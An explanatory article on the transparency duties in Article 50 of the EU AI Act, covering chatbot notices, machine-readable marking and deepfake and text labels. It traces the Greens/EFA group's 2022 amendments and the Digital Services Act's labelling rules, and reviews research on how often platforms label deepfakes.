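# The Greens/EFA group on deepfakes, AI content labelling and transparency in the EU AI Act

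## What does the AI Act require to be disclosed, and who are the Greens/EFA?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns AI systems that the EU bans or treats as high-risk. Article 50 addresses the risk that people may not realise they are talking to a machine, or that a video, recording or text was made by one. It requires the companies that build such systems, and those who use them professionally, to disclose this. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament took part in negotiating these rules and proposed amendments to them in 2022.

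The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament brings together Green parties, the European Free Alliance (an alliance of regionalist parties) and some others, including members from Pirate Parties. It began the current term in July 2024 with 53 of 720 members, making it the sixth-largest of eight groups, so it needs votes from outside the group to pass any amendment. Much of its influence on a law comes through its shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate for the group with the rapporteur, the member leading work on the law for the whole Parliament. Its shadow rapporteurs on the AI Act were Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, and Kim van Sparrentak, from the Dutch party GroenLinks. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate, handled the Act in the culture committee. When the EU reopened the Act with an amending law, the AI Omnibus, van Sparrentak negotiated again, alongside Markéta Gregorová, also a Czech Pirate.

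The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with the transparency rules in Article 52 (now Article 50). Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal in December 2023 in three-way talks known as trilogues. Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The AI Omnibus of July 2026 did not change the wording of the disclosure duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows changes within Article 50 only to the paragraph on codes of practice.

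Article 50 is short and leaves much open. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which appeared on 20 July 2026 and replaced a draft from May. In an accompanying communication, the European Commission (2026) approved the content but postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The other language versions are now on the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. This matters because the Commission reads Article 50 more broadly or more narrowly than its wording suggests in several places.

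The AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. For example, OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and an advertising agency that makes a video with an AI tool is a deployer.

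### Chatbots and AI agents

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission interprets interaction as a two-way exchange, so the duty covers support chatbots and robotic companions but not spam filters or rule-based out-of-office replies. It also does not apply when a customer-service worker uses AI to draft replies, reviews them properly and sends them.

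The disclosure requirement also covers AI agents that book, buy or negotiate on someone's behalf. When a provider cannot predict whether an agent will encounter a human, as is often the case, the Commission wants the agent built to identify itself wherever an encounter is reasonably likely. It also wants agents to disclose whom they are acting for, although Article 50(1) only requires that people know they are interacting with an AI system.

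One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. It cannot be just a line in the terms and conditions, a vague reference to an "assistant" or a general banner stating that a website uses AI. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions, systems that children use, or health and financial advice.

Providers need not give notice where the AI's nature is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard taken from EU consumer law. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly, although so many people have now used chatbots that a broader reading could excuse a large share of them. It reasons that knowing chatbots exist does not mean recognising one in conversation, and that the exception should apply only where almost no doubt remains. Providers cannot rely on it if the system is open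 to the general public and that public includes children, elderly people or others to whom the AI's nature is less obvious. The exception still covers fairly specialised systems, such as a code-review assistant available only to professional developers or a computer-controlled character in a single-player game.

The other exception is for systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. A police chatbot that the public uses to report offences must still disclose that it is an AI system.

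### Machine-readable marking

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. A mark can be a watermark embedded in the content or metadata attached to the file. Either is of little use without a tool to read it, so the European Commission treats detection as a requirement alongside marking, and a provider who marks everything but gives people no way to check for the mark has not complied. The technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art.

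The duty does not apply where a system assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user put in. (There is a law-enforcement exception here as well.) The Commission's examples give a reasonable idea of where the line falls:

| No marking needed | Marking needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Rewriting text so that its style, structure and meaning change |
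| Translating a text | Summarising a text |
| Removing red-eye, blurring a face | Replacing a face |
| Minor cropping or colour correction | Removing a person from a photograph so that its meaning changes |
| Reducing noise in a recording | Synthesising speech in a specific person's voice |

The Commission also excludes some output from the duty, including source code, very short strings such as image captions, and technical material that stays inside a company. The Article mentions none of these exclusions. The Commission infers them from proportionality and from the rule's purpose, which is to help people tell synthetic content from other content. The reasoning seems sensible for source code, which machines execute, but it is the Commission's interpretation of an Article that simply covers "text content".

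### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Article 50(3) applies to deployers rather than providers. Anyone who professionally runs a system that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, or uses such data to sort people into categories such as age or gender, must tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission gives the example of a notice at each entrance to an exhibition room where cameras assign visitors to age groups. The deployer only has to disclose that the system is operating. Reasons and other details fall under data protection law, which also applies. Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime are exempt. The Act separately prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, even if people are told about it, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety uses.

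### Labels on deepfakes

When most people talk about AI labelling, they mean the duty in Article 50(4). Deployers who use AI to generate or manipulate a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake (spelled "deep fake" in the text) as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or altered, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that a person would wrongly take for authentic or truthful. The definition does not cover text.

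The scope of the duty depends heavily on the word "existing". A natural reading would limit it to real people and real places. The European Commission's guidelines extend it to anything that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic video of an invented person can qualify, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The Commission rightly argues that realistic depictions of invented people or places can deceive just as well, but this interpretation is probably the guidelines' biggest stretch of the text and an obvious candidate for a legal challenge.

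Whether content is a deepfake depends on whether it would mislead part of the audience that the deployer could reasonably foresee, regardless of any intent to deceive. That audience may include children or people with little digital experience. Context can also exclude realistic content from the definition. According to the Commission, a film that shows real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie is not a deepfake, but one that uses a digital replica of a dead actor is. An AI-generated product picture in an advertisement is a deepfake if it makes the product look better than it is.

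People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so a deployer cannot meet this requirement with the watermark that the provider embedded under Article 50(2).

A lighter rule applies to a deepfake in a work or programme that is "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. The European Commission reads "evidently" strictly, so the ordinary rule applies to ambiguous cases and to works that are both creative and informative. The lighter rule covers a manipulated picture that plainly mocks a politician's decisions, but not a realistic synthetic influencer who only demonstrates a sponsored product. No disclosure is required where the law authorises the use of a deepfake to detect or prosecute crime.

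### Labels on text

Deployers must also disclose that text is AI-generated or manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission, these matters include politics, public health, consumer safety, the environment and almost anything else that merits public debate. The rule covers an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, but not a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot produces for one user.

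This duty has a much broader exception than the one for deepfakes. Text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The law-enforcement exception also applies. The Commission tries to keep the review condition demanding. A reviewer must engage with the substance and at least check the facts, a spell-check does not count, and any substantive AI change after sign-off voids the exception. Even so, a newspaper with a functioning editorial process can publish AI-written articles without telling readers. The duty therefore falls mainly on those who publish AI text without reading it, such as a website that posts automated articles on EU policy, and they may be the least likely to comply.

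### When and how people must learn of it

Under Article 50(5), the information required by all of these duties must be clear and distinguishable, reach people no later than their first interaction or exposure, and meet existing accessibility rules. The European Commission counts each new viewer's first exposure separately, so a single announcement on the day of publication is not enough. If viewers are likely to join a video partway through, the deployer should repeat the label later where possible, because a label only at the start is inadequate.

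For marking, the information is the result the detection tool returns, and first exposure is the moment when someone chooses to check.

### Who is bound

The duties also apply to providers and deployers outside the EU. Such a provider must comply if it places its system on the EU market, and generally also if people use the system's output in the EU. Such a deployer must comply if it foresees an EU audience, and posting a deepfake on the open internet is enough to meet that condition. Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50.

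The AI Act does not count people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity as deployers. The European Commission gives the example of individuals who make deepfakes in their personal capacity and spread them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional. A platform that merely hosts other people's content is not a deployer either, although the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may impose other duties on it. So when a private person posts a convincing fake of a politician, Article 50 does not require anyone to put a visible label on it. The provider of the AI tool must have marked the file, but viewers learn of the mark only if someone checks for it.

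A label also does not affect whether the content is lawful. Defamatory or sexually abusive material is still illegal even if its maker clearly discloses the use of AI.

### Fines and dates

Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the AI Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, which will cover many of the best-known chatbots. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain.

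Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gave providers of generative systems on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. According to the European Commission, deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, but a text on a matter of public interest that AI wrote before that date needs one if it is first published afterwards.

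### The Code of Practice

The guidelines explain what the duties mean, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out practical ways to meet them. Six independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's press release of 10 June 2026, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). One section covers how providers mark content and make it detectable, and the other covers how deployers label deepfakes and text. The code does not cover chatbot notices or emotion recognition.

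The Code sets a higher standard for marking than the legal minimum. The guidelines allow a provider to use a single technique if it meets the quality requirements. Signatories, however, commit to a multi-layered approach that includes digitally signed metadata, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

In return, signatories have an easier time with regulators. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that the Commission has confirmed the Code as adequate, so authorities will concentrate on whether signatories follow it. They may also count adherence as a mitigating factor when they set a fine. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means, and the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's point by point and expect more requests for information. It calls signing a "legally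 certain" way to demonstrate compliance, which is somewhat generous. According to a recital of the AI Omnibus, such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, so a signatory could still, in principle, lose a case over its marks or labels.

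## What did the Greens/EFA ask for in 2022, and what was adopted?

The Commission's April 2021 proposal dealt with transparency in Article 52, which was shorter than today's Article 50. Providers had to make sure people knew when they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious. Users (now called "deployers") of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems had to inform the people exposed to them. Anyone using an AI system to make a deepfake had to disclose that the content was artificial. The article did not mention AI-written text or machine-readable marking.

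The exceptions were broad. Chatbots and biometric categorisation systems used to fight crime were exempt on much the same terms as today. A deepfake needed no label if the law authorised its use to fight crime, or if its use was "necessary" for freedom of expression or the freedom of the arts and sciences.

### The amendments of June 2022

Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees jointly led the work on the Act. They debated some 3,000 amendments on 30 June 2022, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. Seven of these, dated 13 June, would have rewritten Article 52 and added an Article 52a. Lagodinsky signed them with other Greens/EFA members, including Alviina Alametsä, a Finnish Green. Members sign committee amendments in their own names, so these were not formally the group's position. But Lagodinsky's amendments are a good guide to what the group wanted,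 because he was a shadow rapporteur and the European Parliament (2022) minutes of the debate list him as speaking for the Greens/EFA in both committees.

Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's data, gives the text of the amendments but runs deleted and added words together. Amendment 2273 is clearly a deletion, but the other proposed deletions described here are inferred from the Commission's text and the grammar of the remaining words.

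The table shows what happened to each demand in Parliament's position of June 2023, later published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), and in the adopted law.

| What the amendments asked for | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notices that also cover AI-supported functions, main parameters, human oversight, the person responsible and redress (2264) | Yes, "where appropriate and relevant", but without the main parameters | No |
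| Apparently, no police exception for chatbots (2264) | Exception kept | Exception kept |
| The same fuller notice for biometric systems (2266) | No, but people must consent before the processing of their data | No, only notice that the system is operating |
| No general police exemption from the deepfake label (2273, 2280) | Exemption for any use authorised by law | Exemption for uses authorised by law against crime |
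| No automatic exemption from the label for free expression (2273, 2280) | Exemption kept, plus a lighter label for creative works | No general exemption, but a lighter label for creative works |
| Information that is accessible and easy to understand (2282) | Accessible to vulnerable people, including children | Clear, distinguishable and in line with existing accessibility rules |
| Information in a language of the country concerned (2282) | No | No |
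| Deepfakes of real people only for free or artistic expression, or with explicit consent (2285) | No, but consent enters the definition of a deepfake | No |

The group did not get most of these points into the final text, including the two most ambitious, the fuller notice and Article 52a. It did better on free expression. The law also uses the group's preferred word, "deployer", which Parliament's 2023 position had adopted in other articles but not in this one.

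### The fuller chatbot notice

If an airline's chatbot refuses a refund, Article 50(1) requires only that the passenger know a machine is answering. Amendment 2264 would also have entitled her to be told which parts of the service ran on AI, the main factors the system used, what human oversight there was, who was responsible for the decision and how to have it corrected.

Most of this entered Parliament's position. Under Parliament's text, the notice would have covered the functions that AI enables, any human oversight and who is responsible for decision-making. It would also have explained people's existing rights to object, go to court and seek an explanation. The qualifier "where appropriate and relevant" would sensibly have exempted chatbots that make no decisions about people, but other providers could have cited it to justify disclosing less.

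The Council, which represents national governments, had no such list in its position of December 2022. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets the three institutions' texts side by side as they stood during the trilogues, and only Parliament's has the fuller notice. Article 50(1) lacks it too, so the negotiators must have dropped it during the trilogues. Article 50(1)'s test of what is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed" person comes from the Council's text.

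The Act requires some of this information elsewhere, but only for high-risk systems. Deployers of many such systems must tell people when the systems are used to make, or help make, decisions about them. The rapporteurs had already proposed a duty of this kind in the draft report that the European Parliament published in April 2022. An airline's refund chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, so this duty would not help the passenger.

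Amendment 2266 would have required deployers of biometric systems to provide the same list of information. It also seems to have replaced emotion recognition with remote biometric recognition in the description of the systems covered. Parliament instead chose an arguably stronger protection, requiring deployers to get people's consent before processing their biometric and other personal data, but neither approach became law.

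### Exceptions to the deepfake label

The group's Amendment 2272 kept the Commission's description of a deepfake and the obligation to disclose it, and mainly changed "users" to "deployers". The group disagreed with the Commission mainly about the exceptions. Amendment 2273 deleted those for policing and free expression, and Amendment 2280 replaced them with a clause making all the disclosure duties "without prejudice" to EU law on delaying information to the subjects of ongoing criminal investigations, and to freedom of expression and the arts.

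The amendment would clearly have tightened the rules for the police, who could have delayed telling someone about a deepfake during an investigation but would have had no standing exemption from disclosure. The effect on artists and satirists is harder to judge. The Commission's text required no label on a deepfake that was necessary for free expression. The amendment would have required one by default, and a satirist who objected would probably have had to show that the labelling itself interfered with free expression. In many cases, courts might have reached the same result under either text.

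Parliament's position was looser than the Commission's proposal on official uses because it exempted any deepfake whose use was "authorized by law", whether or not the use related to crime. It also kept the exemption for free expression and added a lighter duty for evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional works. The Council wanted to exempt such works from labelling altogether, subject to safeguards for third parties.

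The trilogues produced stricter rules on expression than either institution had proposed. Article 50(4) keeps Parliament's lighter label for creative works but drops Parliament's general exemption for free expression. A satirical deepfake therefore still needs some disclosure, which is close to what the Greens/EFA members had asked for. They got much less of what they wanted on policing, although the final exemption is limited to crime, as in the Commission's proposal.

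### Article 52a and consent

Amendment 2285 went furthest. Its new Article 52a would have permitted deepfakes of real people only when someone used them to exercise freedom of expression or artistic expression, or when the people shown had given explicit consent. The other amendments in this group concerned what viewers or users must be told, while this one would have given the people depicted some say over whether anyone could make the deepfake.

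The scope of the prohibition depends on its exception for expression, which is potentially very wide. Almost anyone who publishes a video can claim to be expressing something, including someone who fakes a politician's confession. The amendment made the exception subject to "appropriate safeguards for the rights and freedoms of third parties", which would have given courts a basis for rejecting some of these claims, but it set no test for doing so. It had no exception for the police. It also referred to "the use of AI systems" without specifying deployers, so it is unclear whether the rule would have applied to private individuals, whom Article 50 does not cover.

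Parliament did not adopt Article 52a, and consent had a very different effect in its position. The text described a deepfake as content in which people appear to say or do things they did not say or do, "without their consent", so content made with the person's consent needed no label. For example, if an actor had licensed her likeness for a realistic fake interview, the company publishing it would not have had to tell viewers it was fake. Under the Greens/EFA amendments, the company would have had to label the interview even with her consent.

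Parliament's wording also covered only depictions of people, so the duty would not have applied to a fabricated photograph of an explosion with nobody in it. The adopted law returns to the Commission's broader concept, which includes objects, places and events and does not depend on consent. But it leaves out any general rule on when someone may make a deepfake of a real person. The EU returned to prohibition only in 2026, with a much narrower ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

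France has gone further at national level. According to *France prohibits non-consensual deep fakes*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the French Criminal Code now explicitly prohibits sharing deepfakes of people without their consent, with certain exceptions and stricter rules for pornographic ones. Like Article 52a, the French law makes consent central, but it restricts sharing, whereas the amendment would have restricted the use of the AI system itself.

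### Marking and labels on text

The group's amendments to Article 52 include neither machine-readable marking nor labels on text, which are both important parts of Article 50. This may be partly because the amendments predate the release of ChatGPT by about five months.

None of the three versions of Article 52 that Digital Watch compares contains the marking duty, so negotiators probably added it during the trilogues. The published positions do not show who proposed it.

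The rule on text has a clearer history, and it seems to begin with the rapporteurs, Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. In the European Parliament draft report of April 2022, they proposed classifying two kinds of generative system as high-risk:

- systems that write complex text from limited human input, where the result would falsely appear to be human-written and authentic, such as news articles, novels or scientific papers
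- systems that make audio or video deepfakes of real people which significantly distort the original situation

They argued that both could deceive people and should therefore meet the requirements for high-risk systems as well as the transparency rules. This would have been a much heavier burden than a label, because providers would have had to assess whether their systems met the Act's requirements.

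By June 2023, Parliament had extended the transparency article to text by adding text to the description of a deepfake. This would have covered a fabricated interview, but not an AI-written article about a new tax, unless the article falsely depicted what someone had said or done. The Council's version did not cover text. The adopted rule instead covers text on matters of public interest. Parliament can reasonably take credit for bringing text into the negotiations, but the idea does not appear in these Greens/EFA amendments.

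### How much of the wording came from the group?

The fuller chatbot notice in Parliament's position is the strongest evidence of the group's influence. The rapporteurs' draft report did not amend Article 52, so the notice must have been added later. Four of the five items in amendment 2264 appear in Parliament's version, in the same order. Lagodinsky also took part in the negotiations between the political groups, where he could argue for these items.

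This suggests authorship but does not establish it. The committees numbered amendments in the order of the articles they concerned, and the group's seven fall between 2264 and 2285. Other members must have tabled the remaining 15 in that range, any of which could have contained similar language. Interest in Article 52 was uneven, as the amendments of two members from larger groups show. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, a Portuguese Social Democrat, proposed no change to the article in these committees, according to Parltrack. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wanted the Commission to issue guidelines on applying it, as Parltrack records under amendment 2553. The Commission eventually published such guidelines, though Voss may not have been the only member to ask for them.

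The group could also influence the text through the culture committee. Kolaja drafted that committee's opinion on the Act, and the committee adopted it by 24 votes to 0 on 15 June 2022. The lead committees' May 2023 report (European Parliament, 2023) lists him among the rapporteurs of associated committees, which have a larger role than committees that only give an opinion. But with no votes against it, the opinion was a cross-party text, so it is weaker evidence of what the Greens/EFA wanted than Lagodinsky's amendments, even if it carried more weight with the lead committees.

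### Criticism of the deepfake rule

Scholars doubted early on that disclosure would do much about harmful deepfakes. Angelica Fernandez of the University of Luxembourg was surprised that the 2021 proposal covered deepfakes, and she raised concerns about enforcing the new disclosure duty. Labuz (2023), writing before the trilogues ended, agreed with experts who thought the Commission's rules were insufficient or that the Commission had underestimated the threat. He argued that the duty would miss many malicious deepfakes and that people could abuse its exceptions.

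The final text partly addresses the concern about exceptions, because a claim to free expression no longer removes the need for a label. Malicious deepfakes remain a problem, since people who want to deceive an audience have little reason to label their work, and authorities may struggle to identify them. Article 52a would have faced the same difficulty. Its main advantage would have been in cases where the maker is known and the label is clear, but the person shown never agreed to appear. Article 50 gives that person no grounds to object.

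## Do labels on AI content limit disinformation, and what must platforms do?

Labels can help the people who see them, but many realistic fakes on sensitive subjects circulate without one. In August 2026 researchers searched four large platforms for posts on subjects such as war and politics, and only a third of the deepfakes they identified had an AI label. EU law requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create and lists labelling as one way to do so, but it does not strictly require platforms to add labels.

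The Greens/EFA have supported labels on deepfakes, but their main complaint about disinformation is that large platforms profit from spreading it.

### The group's view of disinformation

In a 2021 statement to Parliament's special committee on AI, the group blamed disinformation on the business model of large platforms and did not mention deepfakes. It made a similar argument during the negotiations on the Digital Services Act (DSA). Greens/EFA's *Digital Services Act* (2021), an article-by-article account of a committee's draft, argues that much of the damage from disinformation comes from its viral spread on big platforms, which earn more from extremist and divisive content. On this view, a fake video does most of its harm because a ranking system shows it to millions of people. A false claim typed by a person can spread the same way, and no AI label would apply to it.

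The group therefore concentrated on advertising and ranking. It wanted to ban surveillance advertising, which targets people using profiles of their online behaviour, but could not win a majority in the committee. It did secure wider disclosure of how advertisers target people. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, negotiated the DSA for the group. On the day of the last scheduled trilogue, she said in Greens/EFA's *Digital Services Act final trilogue* (2022) that she wanted the law to put surveillance advertising and platforms' manipulative practices "in their place".

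Since the DSA was adopted, the group has mainly pressed the Commission to enforce it. After Meta announced changes to its content moderation in early 2025, the group secured a debate in Parliament and asked the Commission to use every tool in the DSA, according to a statement republished by EU Reporter as *X/Meta*. The Commission issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, charging X €120 million for its misleading "blue checkmark", poor advertising transparency and obstruction of researchers' access to data. Geese (2025), in *€120 Million Fine for X Sends a Political Signal*, called the fine a necessary but incomplete first step.

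In a January 2026 interview with Stollmeyer, in *A shield without a sword*, Geese described platforms' ranking of posts by engagement (how much people click, share and comment) as a systemic risk to elections and public debate that malicious actors exploit. In her view, the DSA already allows the Commission to force platforms to reduce that risk, but the Commission has chosen not to.

The group connects labelling with disinformation more clearly in Parliament's work on the European Democracy Shield, the Commission's November 2025 plan for protecting democratic debate and elections. A special committee's report on the plan, adopted in June 2026, called for clearer distinctions between synthetic and authentic material and for action against malicious deepfakes, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs step up fight against foreign meddling with EU resilience centre plan* (2026). Before the committee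 vote, the rapporteur, Tomas Tobé, said he had secured the support of the Greens/EFA and two other groups, according to Agence Europe's *Tomas Tobé argues for a stronger European response to foreign interference*.

The full Parliament adopted the report on 15 September by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions, according to the Cyprus News Agency's Πιτσιλλούδης (2026) in *Πράσινο φως από το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο για ισχυρότερη Ευρωπαϊκή Ασπίδα Δημοκρατίας*. The Greens/EFA headlined their press release that day "Commission must overhaul EU Democracy Shield". Support for a broad compromise report is weak evidence that the group sees labels as an important remedy. In her own assessment of the plan, *The shield for democracy is here*, Geese stressed enforcing existing law and gave distortion by algorithms as her example.

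The group also considered responses other than labels when Parliament debated AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media in January 2026. Geese and a member of the liberal Renew group organised a letter from 54 members urging the Commission to "build European social media now", according to Greens/EFA's *Grok/AI* (2026).

Treating labels and disinformation separately makes some sense, because a label describes how a video was made, not whether its message is true. Real footage with a false caption can mislead people just as badly as a deepfake, and an AI-generated illustration can accompany an accurate report. But the group's preferred remedies do not replace labels, because changing how platforms rank posts would not tell viewers that a video is fake.

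### How deepfake labels entered the DSA

The strictest DSA rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the systemic risks their services pose, including risks to elections, public security, public health and fundamental rights, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Under Article 35(1)(k), these measures can include putting prominent markings on realistic but false images, audio and video, and giving users an easy way to indicate such content themselves.

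The DSA's wording closely resembles the AI Act's definition of a deepfake, but it covers generated or manipulated content whatever the technique, so a fake made by hand in Photoshop can fall under it.

Parliament originally wanted a firmer rule. Its negotiating position of January 2022 provided that a very large platform that became aware of a deepfake "shall label" it in a way users could clearly see, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The adopted law lists labelling as one of several possible measures, so this article does not automatically require a platform to label a video it knows is fake.

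Under Parliament's version, a platform's duty began only when it became aware of a deepfake, which gave platforms little reason to look for them. The adopted version is broader in this respect, because its duty to reduce systemic risks covers how the whole service works, including how the platform finds deepfakes. Whether that makes up for the lost obligation depends on how strictly the Commission enforces the new duty, which is what Geese complains about.

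It is unclear what part the Greens/EFA played in this clause. Geese took part in the negotiations, but that is not enough to credit the group with the idea. In its account of the committee's draft, the group claimed credit for other provisions by amendment number, including a ban on manipulative interface design and a right to challenge removal orders in court. Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes on constitution for the internet* (2022), published the day Parliament adopted its position, described the DSA as a framework for dealing with hate speech, disinformation and surveillance-based advertising, among other things, but did not list deepfakes.

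Some of the group's other DSA positions are hard to reconcile with large-scale labelling, because no platform can check millions of uploads by hand. The group counted it as a success that the committee's draft did not oblige services to use automated tools for content moderation. It also tried to delete an article protecting platforms that voluntarily search for illegal content, because it distrusted unaccountable moderation by private companies. The group could reasonably answer that having software read a mark in a file is less intrusive than having it judge what a post means, but this answer works only for files that still have their marks.

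The Commission made labelling a clearer expectation in its election guidelines of March 2024, which recommended that very large platforms label deepfakes prominently, offer users simple labelling tools and keep the label on content when others share it on the same platform (Sekwenz, 2026, *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*). A code of conduct on disinformation followed in 2025. Its signatories, among them Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, committed to policies against manipulative uses of generative AI, including user warnings and proactive detection.

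### A fake video of a candidate

Suppose a campaign uses an AI tool to make a video in which a rival candidate appears to confess to taking bribes.

Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the company that provides the tool must make sure the file carries a detectable machine-readable mark. It does not have to put a visible label on the video.

The campaign is a deployer, so Article 50(4) requires it to label the video visibly. The lighter rule for satire would not apply, because the confession is made to look real.

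A private supporter then reposts the video. The AI Act does not require her to label it, because she is not a deployer. If she uses the platform's share button, the election guidelines recommend that the platform keep any label attached. If she downloads the video and uploads it elsewhere, a label that the first platform displayed beside it can disappear. The second platform's terms may require her to add a new one.

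The platform that shows the video is not a deployer either. If it is very large, the DSA requires it to reduce systemic risks to elections, and the Commission expects it to consider labelling deepfakes as one way to do so. Missing this one video would not necessarily break the law, but a pattern of missing such videos could be evidence that the platform's measures are inadequate. A smaller platform has no duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Both must deal with reports that the video is illegal, which is a separate question from whether it needs a label.

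So only the campaign has a direct legal duty to tell viewers that this video is fake, and it has the strongest motive not to disclose it. If the campaign doesn't tell them, the next best hope is that the platform detects the provider's mark and adds its own label.

### What platforms label in practice

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. At the end of August 2026, they used new accounts to collect 10,722 public posts by searching for 15 keywords related to systemic risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake".

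Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. They applied the Commission's July 2026 guidelines on deepfakes and judged each post as a viewer with limited digital skills might see it. They found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts from the risk-related searches. Only 14 of those 43, or 33%, had one of the platform's AI labels, whether the creator or the platform had added it. The deepfakes included fabricated war footage and many depictions of politicians. Where view counts were available, the median was 160,000.

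The numbers are too small to rank the platforms reliably, and because they come from keyword searches, they do not describe everything on these services. The researchers also counted a post as generated or manipulated only when they saw clear signs of it. Five posts they had marked as unclear or showing no such signs turned out to have AI labels, so they probably missed some of the most convincing fakes. The 33% figure is a rough estimate, but it would have to be very wrong for labelling to look dependable.

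In a more direct test in September, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then uploaded them from an empty account on each platform. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

| Platform | Must creators label realistic AI content? | Test uploads labelled | AI labels visible without opening the description |
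|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Yes for video and audio, no for images | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | Yes | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | No | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | Yes | 5 of 8 | 82% |

(The last column comes from the full collection of posts, not the upload test.)

The upload test took place before existing AI tools had to comply with the marking duty. But 15 of the 17 files already carried machine-readable signals that the researchers could detect with free tools, so most of the failures lay with the platforms. X missed both files from CapCut, TikTok missed both from OpenAI, and YouTube missed the one from Grok. Even if every AI provider complied, platforms would still miss such files unless they also looked for each other's marks.

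Platforms also remove many of the marks. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts, most of the marks were gone, although Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still detect theirs. If our private supporter downloads the fake confession and posts it on another platform, that platform may have no mark to detect. This is a good reason to combine several kinds of mark, as the Code of Practice does. But someone determined to deceive can still try to strip the marks, and automatic detection is much harder without them.

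Labelling seems to be improving. In June 2025, the research group AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI content it identified on TikTok and under a quarter on Instagram, even counting hashtags in captions as labels. In the 2026 sample, 58% of AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts had a platform label or a visible disclosure in the content itself. The methods differ too much for a close comparison, but platforms now apply a larger share of labels automatically rather than relying on creators to add them.

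Platforms report removing synthetic content far more often than labelling it. The DSA requires them to submit their moderation decisions to a public database, where Sekwenz found about 153 million entries tagged as synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. Around 130 million recorded removals and only 1.4 million (about 1%) recorded labels. Facebook alone accounts for about 118 million of the entries. Platforms may apply many labels that they do not report to the database, so the public can learn little about labelling from it. The entries also do not show whether platforms remove most deepfakes, or whether they remove the content because it is synthetic.

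### Would more labels help?

Broadcasters objected in June 2026 that audiences will ignore labels if they appear on everything. The worry is reasonable, because AI now has a part in so much routine production that viewers would learn very little from a label on every use. Labels can also end up on harmless material. Sekwenz cites a study of TikTok's COVID-19 warning labels in which 37.3% of the videos examined by hand had a warning despite containing benign information. An unnecessary AI label could harm a broadcaster, because some experiments have found that such labels reduce belief in true claims.

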